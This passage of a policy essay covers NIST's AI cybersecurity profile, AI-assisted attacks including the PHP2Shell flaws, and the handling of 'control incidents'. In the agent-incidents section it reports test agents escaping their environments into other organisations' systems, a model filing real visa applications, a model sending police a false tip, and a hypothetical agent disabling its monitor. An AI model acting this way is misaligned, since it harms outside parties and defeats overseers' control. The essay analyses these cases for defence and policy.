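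- **The test data.** A buyer needs to know the proportion of attacks, which attacks the test included, and whether the supplier had seen them while building the product.
- **The workload.** Suppliers could report recall at a fixed number of false alerts, such as 50 per million events, so that nobody can improve one figure by quietly worsening the other.
- **The role of people.** A result for the tool alone is different from one in which an analyst corrected its mistakes.
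- **The version and date.** A supplier can change the model or its settings after the test.

If a tool's override rate is low, with analysts reversing only 1% of its decisions, the tool may be very good, or the analysts may be approving its decisions without checking them. Planting a few cases with known answers would help show which is true.

### Using AI to fill in a profile

NIST has further developed the use of AI for reporting, a defensive use. MeriTalk reports that on 19 August 2026 NIST released a draft guide on using generative AI to work with the CSF. Comments are due by 15 October (Vance, 2026, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*).

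NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026) covers three tasks: comparing an organisation's policies with the CSF's Govern outcomes, drafting a Current Profile and drafting a Target Profile. For each, NIST supplies a sample prompt and files from the fictional Halverston Community Bank, so that readers can try the method without uploading their own confidential information. For a Current Profile, a user gives the AI tool security policies, interview notes and earlier assessments, and the tool fills in a spreadsheet with the policies and practices that correspond to each outcome. NIST suggests that this could cut the time needed for a first draft from weeks to hours.

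The saving is plausible because much of the work is reading long documents and matching passages to the CSF's 106 outcomes. It could also make the CSF practical for organisations that would never have written a profile by hand. An AI tool may also detect that a policy contradicts an audit finding 200 pages away.

However, an AI tool can only work from the documents it receives. Suppose the housing association's policy requires staff to test the backups every quarter, but nobody has ever restored one. The tool could quote the policy correctly and record PR.DS-11 as a strength, and a reviewer who checked the entry against the policy would find that they agreed.

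NIST anticipates part of this problem. In its sample prompt, it tells the tool to use only the supplied documents, cite them and say when they do not cover an outcome. It also asks for a list of entries that rest on "documented process rather than observed practice". For the association, that list should include PR.DS-11, so the manager would know to try restoring a backup. This is probably the most valuable instruction in the guide, because it shows users which entries they still need to test.

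NIST also recommends review by qualified people and suggests comparing the results of several AI tools. The comparison can catch an invented citation or a passage that one tool misread, but not a false policy statement, because every tool reads the same document. A qualified reviewer can also miss a false statement if they only read the documents.

A profile written by a language model may look more reliable than one written by hand. A tired manager tends to leave blanks and write "not sure", and these are useful warnings. A model can produce 106 complete entries in a consistent style, and an insurer or board member may take the consistency as a sign of care. The guide describes its examples as a possible approach, not an assurance method, but that note can easily be lost when someone copies the spreadsheet into a report.

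A simple precaution would be to add a column for the date and result of each outcome's last test and the name of the person who ran it. The AI tool could fill in the column from test records but would have to leave it blank where none existed. The association's profile would then have many blanks, each marking an outcome with no record of testing.

### Whether NIST should set a performance standard

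In the Defend column, NIST encourages organisations to use AI without saying how well it should perform. Critics can reasonably object that this helps suppliers more than buyers. A supplier can point to a NIST row that recommends AI for network monitoring, and the row sets no numerical threshold that would rule out a poor product. NIST's general advice to evaluate maturity leaves each buyer to devise its own test, which a small organisation cannot do.

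The usual reply is that AI tools change too quickly for a fixed standard. Evidence from Glasswing partly supports this. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on two established benchmarks, and researchers had to build harder ones to tell the best models apart. A pass mark that NIST chose in December 2025 might have been trivial to meet by the following summer. A suitable pass mark also depends on how many analysts the buyer has available to handle false alarms.

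These are good arguments against a single pass mark, but not against a standard way of reporting results. Precision will still be calculated the same way next year, and suppliers will still need to state how many attacks were in the test data. NIST could ask every supplier to report recall at the same number of false alerts without setting a minimum level of performance. The buyer could then set the acceptable number of missed attacks, much as organisations fill in the blanks in SP 800-53 controls, and the supplier would have to show results in the same units.

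The test data would still need regular replacement, and somebody would have to pay for it. There is little public material to build on, since only one of the roughly fifteen benchmarks that Epoch collected focused explicitly on defence. It tests whether a model can read reports about attackers and write rules that detect them. This is useful but covers a small part of what NIST lists under Defend. Developing such tests is close to NIST's main work as a measurement agency, and it could publish them separately so that the Profile did not need a new edition each time the tests changed.

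Until common tests exist, a buyer can run a small test of its own. It could have a new tool process a month of the buyer's events without the power to act, add some simulated attacks, and count the false alerts and missed attacks. The result would apply only to that network and that version of the tool, but it would be more useful to the buyer than an accuracy figure from a supplier's brochure.

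## Defending against attacks carried out with AI

Attackers can find and exploit flaws with the same models that defenders use. The Profile's third Focus Area, Thwart, covers resisting such attacks. Its advice faced a hard test in autumn 2026, when AI-assisted attacks rose sharply. In October, two serious flaws came to light in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Britain's cyber security agency mostly recommended familiar precautions, but by December it wanted organisations to take them much faster than usual.

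### What Thwart asks for

Megas and colleagues write that AI-enabled attacks differ from others in their speed and scale, in how easily people can launch them, and in the "dynamic and optimized nature of AI". The last phrase is vague, but it may refer to one of their examples, in which attackers use AI to keep producing new forms of malicious software so that antivirus programs that look for known patterns, called signatures, fail to recognise it. In another example, AI collects details about a person from social media and writes a convincing email to them, or imitates a colleague's voice. In a third, AI agents carry out most of an attack, from exploring a network to stealing passwords and collecting data.

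Thwart calls for organisations to update their staff training and support it with automated defences for email and logins. Older courses taught people to look for poor spelling, which attackers can now fix with a language model. Training in procedures remains more effective. A finance clerk who follows the long-standing advice to ring a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details will catch most fakes, however good the email is.

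Under Thwart, NIST gives priority 1 to maintaining and replacing software (PR.PS-02) and to handling vulnerability reports (ID.RA-08). The warning about signatures implies that defenders should detect malicious programs by what they do as well as what they look like, which many security products already do. Three outcomes under Respond have priority 1, but none under Recover does. That is odd, because an organisation that expects faster attacks should also expect more of them to succeed, and will then need to restore its systems quickly.

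Little of this is new. In the Thwart cells of seven of the Profile's first eight rows, NIST says only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The space for references in the first three rows contains a note that AI-specific ones are still to come. The exception is GV.RM-02, on how much risk an organisation is willing to accept, where NIST suggests that AI-enabled attacks may call for new limits. This is one of the more useful ideas under Thwart. A housing association that takes a month to install updates has accepted a certain risk, perhaps without noticing, and that risk grows when attackers work faster.

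Thwart is therefore mostly a judgement about which ordinary cybersecurity outcomes matter more once attackers have AI. NIST expresses that judgement largely through the priorities it assigns to those outcomes. It prefers to drop the priorities, which would remove much of what Thwart adds.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The earlier landmark is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group, which Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. The campaign was new in its speed and in how little human labour it needed, but it used familiar methods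 and mainly widely available hacking tools. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software that lets AI agents run an attack. This software was designed for authorised security tests. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission.

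The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools the AI agents use "provide no new capability". Its account supports NIST's claims about the speed, scale and ease of AI attacks. It gives less support to the claim about adaptability, since persistence can mean trying more things for longer.

AI can make an attack much more dangerous without any new technique. A human intruder has limited time and may never look at the one server an organisation forgot to update. An AI agent can try every known weakness on every machine with little effort, so a single oversight is more likely to matter. Martin says this leaves organisations that neglect the basics with a smaller margin for error.

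The NCSC's assessment covers only attacks that somebody noticed, so it probably under-represents attacks that use unknown flaws, which are harder to notice. Megas and colleagues expect many AI-enabled attacks to go undetected until defenders understand them better.

Earlier in November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had attributed the risk of worse attacks to old vulnerabilities that people can now find and exploit on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the later statement about a rise in attacks, because those attacks used weaknesses that were already well known. The NCSC also forecast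 AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed (NCSC, 2026, *Cyber chief*).

### The PHP flaws

PHP runs on web servers and builds the pages that visitors see. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger without a password run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the history up to the leak, and later reports supply the rest:

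| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw, but nobody knows a way to exploit it |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the underlying problem, and Calif shows that it is exploitable |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | Details leak online |
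| 21 October | PHP releases the patches; companies and governments take hundreds of websites offline |
| 22 October | Analysts report attempts on a large scale |
| 26 October | Reports confirm successful attacks, on a researcher's decoy servers |
| 28 October | A news report describes 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government |
| 19 November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix |

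The longest delay was unrelated to AI. In 2024 the PHP security team considered several repairs, but each would have broken existing software, created new ways to crash a server or forced many outside developers to change their extensions. The team needed consensus and could not reach it, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this a "structural failure" and blames the decision process and a lack of resources.

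Calif's audit, part of an OpenAI programme to secure open-source software, took only 12 days to turn a theoretical worry into an emergency. Preparing the release took another 71 days. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) reports the account of an engineer at the Foundation, who said that the faulty pattern could occur in many places and that missing one would have meant another release. PHP distributes only source code, so the fix also had to pass through Debian, Red Hat and other organisations that package it for users. Meanwhile, suppliers of web application firewalls, which filter requests before they reach a site, prepared rules to protect sites that would patch late.

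All this depended on secrecy, which failed at the end. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, which kept circulating after the firm deleted it. PHP brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, and could not move faster because the fix was still being packaged. That morning Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, published patched versions more than six hours before everyone else. An attacker could study those packages to work out the flaws while most users had no patch to install. The PHP engineer told Barnes that people can now turn a patch into an attack much faster.

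InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes many operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. With an up-to-date software inventory (ID.AM-02), they could have answered the first question in minutes.

Old software was a bigger obstacle. Greig cites a count by the malware-analysis service VirusTotal, which found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them ran unsupported versions, which PHP's October patches did not cover. Only 85,000 had been on the latest releases before the emergency. The counts do not show how many systems were vulnerable, but the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. These findings are good evidence for NIST's decision to give PR.PS-02 priority 1 under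 Thwart.

News reports disagreed on how bad the attacks were, mainly because some counted attempts and others counted successes. Arghire's (2026) *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* counts attempts as exploitation and reports that mass activity began soon after the release. On the evening of 21 October, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) could not establish how many attacks had worked, if any. By 26 October, some attacks had succeeded on the decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation. Two days later, Corvin's (2026) *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* reported the most serious case, attributing the 24 compromised firewalls to hackers linked to China, with targets in four countries.

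Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, concluded that coordinated disclosure had largely averted a wave of mass hacking, helped by the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. Evidence from the first days supports this and shows that AI had not given every attacker a working exploit within a day. The Foundation found no working attack among several that circulated on the evening of the leak, and the engineer told Barnes that some published demonstrations worked only on specially modified systems.

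### Is ordinary practice fast enough?

One view is that existing frameworks are enough if organisations apply them. The NCSC's November statement is the best evidence for this, and much of the PHP case fits too. The unsupported versions and missing inventories were not specific to AI, and the CSF already lists outcomes that cover both. Critics of new AI frameworks can fairly argue that the money would do more good if organisations spent it on replacing old software.

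The opposing view is that attackers now move so quickly that organisations can follow their usual procedures correctly and still be too late. The clearest evidence is Amazon's detection, which came four days before any patch existed. Whittaker thinks those attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. Independent discovery is plausible because Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day, and within two weeks another company, Wiz, reported further ways to exploit it. All three were deliberately looking for flaws in PHP, but attackers can do the same. Keeping a flaw secret for 71 days is risky if others can find it with similar tools.

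The NCSC itself gave this view more support on 1 December, a week after its reassuring statement. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that nobody had planted a flaw for them to find, and that the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. A test like this measures what models can do but gives little evidence of how often criminals are doing it.

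Patching within hours would be a big change. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the critical flaws on a US government list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Mass exploitation appeared after a median of five days. Cyber Essentials, the NCSC-backed certification scheme for British organisations, has long allowed 14 days to patch serious flaws.

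The effect of faster attacks depends on how quickly an organisation patches. If it installs a patch $t_p$ days after release, and attacks begin $t_a$ days after release (a negative number if they begin before it), then it is exposed to them for

$$\max(0,\; t_p-t_a)$$

days. The last column here uses the date of Amazon's detection:

| Patch installed | Exposure if attacks begin 5 days after release | Exposure if attacks begin 4 days before release |
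|---|---|---|
| 1 day after release | None | 5 days |
| 14 days after release | 9 days | 18 days |
| 55 days after release | 50 days | 59 days |

The earlier attacks lengthen the slowest organisation's exposure from 50 days to 59. It would gain far more by cutting its patching time to 14 days, which is ordinary good practice. The fastest organisation goes from no exposure to five days, and for four of those days it has no patch to install. During that time it has to rely on other protections, such as keeping a system off the public internet or limiting what an intruder can reach from it.

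Before the patch was released on 21 October, probably only a few skilled attackers knew about the PHP flaws. Afterwards, anyone could study the patch. A small charity could reasonably worry most about the days after the release, but those running a government network that skilled attackers want to enter also have to worry about the days before it.

Both views are therefore right, but about different organisations. Most organisations have a lot to gain from applying existing guidance properly, since the attacks that the NCSC described in November used no new weaknesses. But the usual timetable no longer suits internet-facing systems, even where the recommended measures are still sound.

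The Profile gives no timetable. Megas and colleagues warn that the speed and scale of AI attacks make it harder to respond "within typical timelines", but they don't specify those timelines or what should replace them. Priority 1 marks the outcomes to work on first, not how quickly an organisation must act once a flaw appears. A company could put PR.PS-02 at the top of its list, adopt a policy of monthly updates and record the outcome as achieved. NIST's control catalogue is slightly more demanding, because its control on fixing flaws, SI-02, requires organisations to install security updates within a set period, although each organisation chooses the period.

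There are good reasons not to set one patching deadline for everyone. A hospital can't restart some machines whenever a patch arrives, and installing updates within hours leaves little time to test them. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of the November patches completed an earlier fix, so even organisations that had updated promptly in October had to update again. No IT department can treat every fix as an emergency when Linux can produce a thousand in a month.

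NIST could still ask each organisation to set its own time limits, in hours or days, for responding to a few situations, such as a critical flaw in an internet-facing system, and to record how long its last response took. This would make GV.RM-02 much more concrete. An insurer could compare the record with the limit, and a manager who always missed the limit could use the record as evidence for a bigger budget.

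Organizations can also remove some of the delay before an emergency. Suppose the housing association's website runs on PHP and tenants use it to report repairs. The flaws leak on a Tuesday afternoon, and no patch is available until Wednesday. The IT manager can take the site offline that evening, but only if the association has already authorized the manager to do so without a board meeting and has given tenants a phone number to ring about a burst pipe.

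## Incidents caused by AI agents

Some incidents earlier in 2026 had no attacker, unlike the attacks that autumn, which had people behind them even if AI did much of the work. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports similar disclosures by Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both later admitted that the incidents went further than they had first reported, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026).

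In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form had instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

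### Why plans for attackers fit poorly

According to RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a typical incident response plan assumes a human adversary who steals a password, moves from machine to machine and takes data. Under such a plan, staff look for signs of an intruder, close the stolen account, restore damaged systems and tell the people whose data leaked.

Most of those steps work less well when the company's own agent causes the incident. The agent uses an account the company gave it, so there is no intruder to find. Closing the account stops that agent, but the next copy of the same model may do the same thing. Backups don't help much if nothing is damaged. The harm may also fall on an organisation that has never dealt with the developer and doesn't know an AI system was involved.

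NIST's main guide to incident response, SP 800-61r3, is a CSF Community Profile. But NIST wrote it for cybersecurity incidents, as Nelson (2026) points out in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. NIST began to address this gap before the summer's disclosures, with a workshop in May that drew more than 400 people. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report covers harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems, and lists an update of SP 800-61 as future work.

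### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026 NIST published guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

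The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be meant to define the task or to keep people in charge, and they can be implicit. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. In "control incident", "control" means keeping an agent within its limits, not the specific safeguards that NIST's catalogue calls controls.

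In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal steals a model's weights | Yes | No |
| An attacker's email makes an assistant leak files, as in EchoLeak | Yes | No, because the attacker directed the assistant |
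| An agent under test breaks into another company's server on its own initiative | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorised, from an account it is allowed to use | Debatable | Yes |
| A test model files real visa applications | Debatable | Probably |

The two entries are debatable because the older definition is broad. NIST takes it from US law, and it includes violations of security and acceptable use policies. A lawyer could argue that a fake visa application violates the website's terms. The new term is still useful because it gives investigators a reason to examine the agent's behaviour even when no computer involved is damaged.

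The new definition excludes cases where an attacker misleads the agent. The agencies treat actions that result from a prompt injection, or from a backdoor planted in the model, as instructed. The distinction is useful because the remedy for an injection is to limit what outsiders' text can make the agent do, while an agent that oversteps by itself may need different training or a narrower task. But a company has to know the cause before it can classify the event, and in the first hour the logs may show only that an agent opened files it should have left alone. Classification is even harder when an injected instruction starts the agent off and it then does things the attacker never asked for.

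### How the guidance extends the CSF

The guidance contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
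| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. notifying government; 10. sharing information publicly |

The Prepare stage covers the CSF's Govern, Identify and Protect functions. Reporting is a separate stage, although the CSF includes it in Respond and Recover. Many of the numbered items under each practice are labeled with the code of a CSF outcome, so a company that already has a CSF Profile can see where the new advice fits.

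Item 1.1, for example, applies least privilege to the information, systems and tools that an agent can reach. The item has the code PR.AA-05, so a company can apply it with its existing access system.

Item 1.3, which has no CSF code, advises developers to give agents instructions that clearly state the scope of the task and any restrictions. Ordinary software doesn't need such instructions because it has no discretion about how to do its job. The nearest equivalent is briefing a new employee, which also states restrictions without enforcing them.

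The instructions also affect how people classify an incident afterwards. For example, an agent might complete a real form when the developer meant it to complete a practice copy. If the instructions only said to complete the form, the developer has to argue about whether they implied that limit, but there is little room for dispute if they restricted the agent to the practice copy.

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports experts' view that established security and policy measures can largely control these risks, which supports the choice to extend the CSF. This view is plausible for prevention, where most of the advice is familiar. It is less plausible for reporting, because there is no settled practice for a company whose product has accessed someone else's system without authorization.

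### Who should be told, and when

Affected parties come first in the Report stage. The agencies also advise developers to set up a channel for receiving incident reports from outsiders (item 2.3). An outsider may notice the problem first, but the channel is useful only to people who can tell which company's agent was involved.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a second Anthropic case, in which one of the company's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a strict deadline counted from discovery would have saved days at most. The visa application from May went unnoticed for even longer. A useful rule would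 therefore have to cover how often developers check what their agents have done and how quickly they report what they find.

For government, the guidance creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses are worth collecting because they can reveal a weak safeguard before it fails completely.

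The White House is building another reporting channel. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of a system meant to give early warning from AI developers of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Someone who jailbreaks a model is directing it, so many of those events would not be control incidents. Developers may therefore report some events through both channels and others through only one.

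Part of the difficulty is that the reports serve different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange between companies, researchers and governments so that everyone can learn, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues for tying reporting to the public purposes it serves. For incidents caused by agents, that would probably mean an early report for CISA and a later one for NIST. CISA can warn other possible victims with a few facts on the first day, even if some turn out to be wrong. NIST needs a full account of causes to improve its guidance, and can wait a month for it.

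Companies may also change what they put in the reports depending on who reads them. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at CAISSI, the NIST centre that helped write the guidance, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A developer might write less freely if it expected political officials to read a report meant for engineers.

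### What to publish

Practice 10 is to share information publicly. After Anthropic's disclosure, the task force went further and demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". The same day, Anthropic published a report confirming several incidents, including the one in Philadelphia. Curi and colleagues note that the report gave no details about the other government agencies involved.

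Disclosing an incident both immediately and fully is hard. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to add to their first accounts of the summer's incidents, but a company that waits until it is sure leaves other possible victims uninformed. The practical answer is to publish early, mark what is still uncertain and issue dated corrections.

Legal risk is a harder obstacle to overcome. The guidance calls for preserved evidence, root-cause analysis and after-action reports. Hoefer says these reports can record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other developers could use that information to avoid the same mistake, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it against the company. He cites work by the think tank GovAI that recommends covering near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reporting.

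One way to encourage reporting is to reduce the penalties for companies that disclose incidents. The task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on a software vendor's website. This limit would not protect companies from lawsuits by affected parties, and it shouldn't, because an organisation that pays to clean up after someone else's agent has a fair claim to compensation.

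### How to score severity

Johnson writes that many of the developers' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. No agency could investigate them all, so someone has to decide which ones matter. The agencies advise each organisation to set in advance its indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses (item 2.1, codes ID.RA-06 and RS.MA-03). They say some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity, but they don't provide a severity scale and list severity scores as an area for future work.

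They name two factors, the uninstructed actions themselves and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. An incident can rate high on one and low on the other. The visa applications crossed a clear boundary 20 times but did little damage. If another agent, inside a developer's own laboratory, switched off the program that monitors it, nobody outside would be affected, but many engineers would find this more alarming because the agent's next action might go unseen. A scale based on damage would rank the laboratory case below the visa applications, even though it involves a greater loss of oversight. Two separate scores would be more useful than one combined score.

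The false police tip fits neither factor well. It damaged no system, but it could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person. A scale for agents needs to cover harm to people as well as to computers.

Incident counts will be hard to compare as long as each developer defines its own severity scale. One company might report 40 serious incidents and another four because the first sets a lower threshold or searches more thoroughly. Public comparisons would then make the more careful company look worse.

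Independent auditors could make the scores more credible, and the agencies recommend working with them. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when established incident response firms are available. A serious incident probably calls for both, because the firms know how to reconstruct a break-in and the research groups know more about how models behave.

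### The affected parties, and the case for voluntary guidance

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism has merit because the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for the companies that run the agents. If a developer's test agent got into a housing association's records system, the IT manager would need to know which tenants' files it had opened and whether copies remained. Much of that evidence would be in the developer's logs, and because the guidance is voluntary, the developer could refuse the association's request to see them.

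Hengesbaugh (2026) observes in *Thought for the week* that few organisations have updated their response plans for AI incidents. The training organisation SANS suggests starting by checking whether the plan covers a supplier's internal test breaching your systems: whom to call, what to request and what you owe your customers. An association could write the answers into its contract with an AI supplier, but the contract would not help if a developer it has never heard of caused the breach.

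Nothing in the guidance is mandatory. A week earlier, the task force declared that notifying and correcting incidents is "not optional", but it did not make clear what the penalties would be or how it would enforce this. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the declaration as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. AI leaders signed an accord with President Trump in September, which Trump called "morally binding".

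The case for voluntary guidance is that the field is too new for good rules. The definition of a control incident is untested, there is no severity scale, and NIST's workshop report still lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as unfinished work. A legal duty based on today's definitions could produce thousands of reports about trivial events, or lead companies to word their agents' instructions so loosely that no action counts as uninstructed.

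Binding rules also take a long time to finalize, even in a mature field. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents. The planned rule would give them 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransomware payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In November the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). By contrast, the agencies issued their guidance on agents within months of the first disclosures.

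These arguments are strong for near-misses and severity scores, where a bad definition would do lasting damage, but much weaker for the duty to tell an affected party. An organisation needs to know that an agent has entered its systems, however the event is classified, and a rule requiring the developer to notify it and hand over the relevant logs would not need a severity scale. Anthropic's disclosures show that a company may report incidents without such a rule, but no one can know how many companies have had incidents and not disclosed them.

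Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. But Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so it is unclear whether the reporting duty applies when an agent leaves a test environment by itself.

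## How voluntary guidance becomes a requirement

Voluntary security guidance can become binding. Customers may insist on it, a law may refer to it, a government may write it into contracts, or a court may use it to judge whether a company was careful enough. A voluntary British code for AI became a formal standard in Europe within a year, but following that standard doesn't yet prove that a company meets EU law.

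### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. It planned from the start to submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on this plan in 2024, and 80% of the 123 responses were in favour.

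ETSI moved quickly, probably because it started from a nearly finished text. On 23 April ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles divided into 72 provisions. On 8 December it adopted a full European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to the UK code and to earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

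Turning the specification into a standard required wider agreement. National standards organisations voted on the text, and ETSI expects the vote to strengthen the standard's authority in global markets. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) gives these organisations until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard. Companies can still choose whether to follow it.

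The principles follow an AI system through five phases of its life:

| Phase | Principles | One provision of the UK code, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: awareness, design, threats, human responsibility | 2.4: assess the AI-specific risks of any external component |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 6.4: publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities |
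| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | 10.1: tell users where and how the system will use their data |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 12.1: log what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal | 13.2: delete data and settings securely when retiring a system |

The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company that ignores a "shall" can't honestly claim to follow the code, but the code is voluntary, so a "shall" doesn't create a legal duty. ETSI uses the same two words in its standards and bans "must", except in direct quotations.

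Of the code's 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 are only recommendations. Recommendations make up four of the five provisions on human responsibility, four of the six on testing and three of the four on monitoring. The caution is understandable because practice in these areas is still unsettled, but it leaves gaps. For example, the code requires a company to keep logs but only recommends analysing them, so a company could meet every requirement without ever reading its logs.

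Commenters asked NIST to assign responsibility, and the code does this better than the Profile. Most principles name the groups they mainly apply to, such as Developers, who create or adapt AI systems, and System Operators, who deploy them. The housing association is a System Operator and its supplier is a Developer. If the supplier knows of a threat it can't resolve, such as prompt injection, it has to tell the association (3.2), which has to tell its staff.

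### Which one could an auditor test?

Provision 5.1 of the code and outcome ID.AM-02 of the Profile both ask for an inventory:

| | UK code, 5.1 | Profile, ID.AM-02 |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks for | A comprehensive inventory of assets, including how they connect and depend on each other | Inventories of software, services and systems |
| AI-specific detail | None | Models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions |
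| Who is responsible | Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators | The organisation |
| Status | A requirement for anyone who claims to follow the code | An outcome that each organisation prioritises for itself |

An auditor could check an inventory against provision 5.1 or the Profile in the same way, by using network records to list the AI services that staff contacted last month and looking for each one in the inventory. The housing association fails provision 5.1 because its inventory omits its AI assistant. Under the Profile, the same omission is only a gap, which the association plans to close within 30 days.

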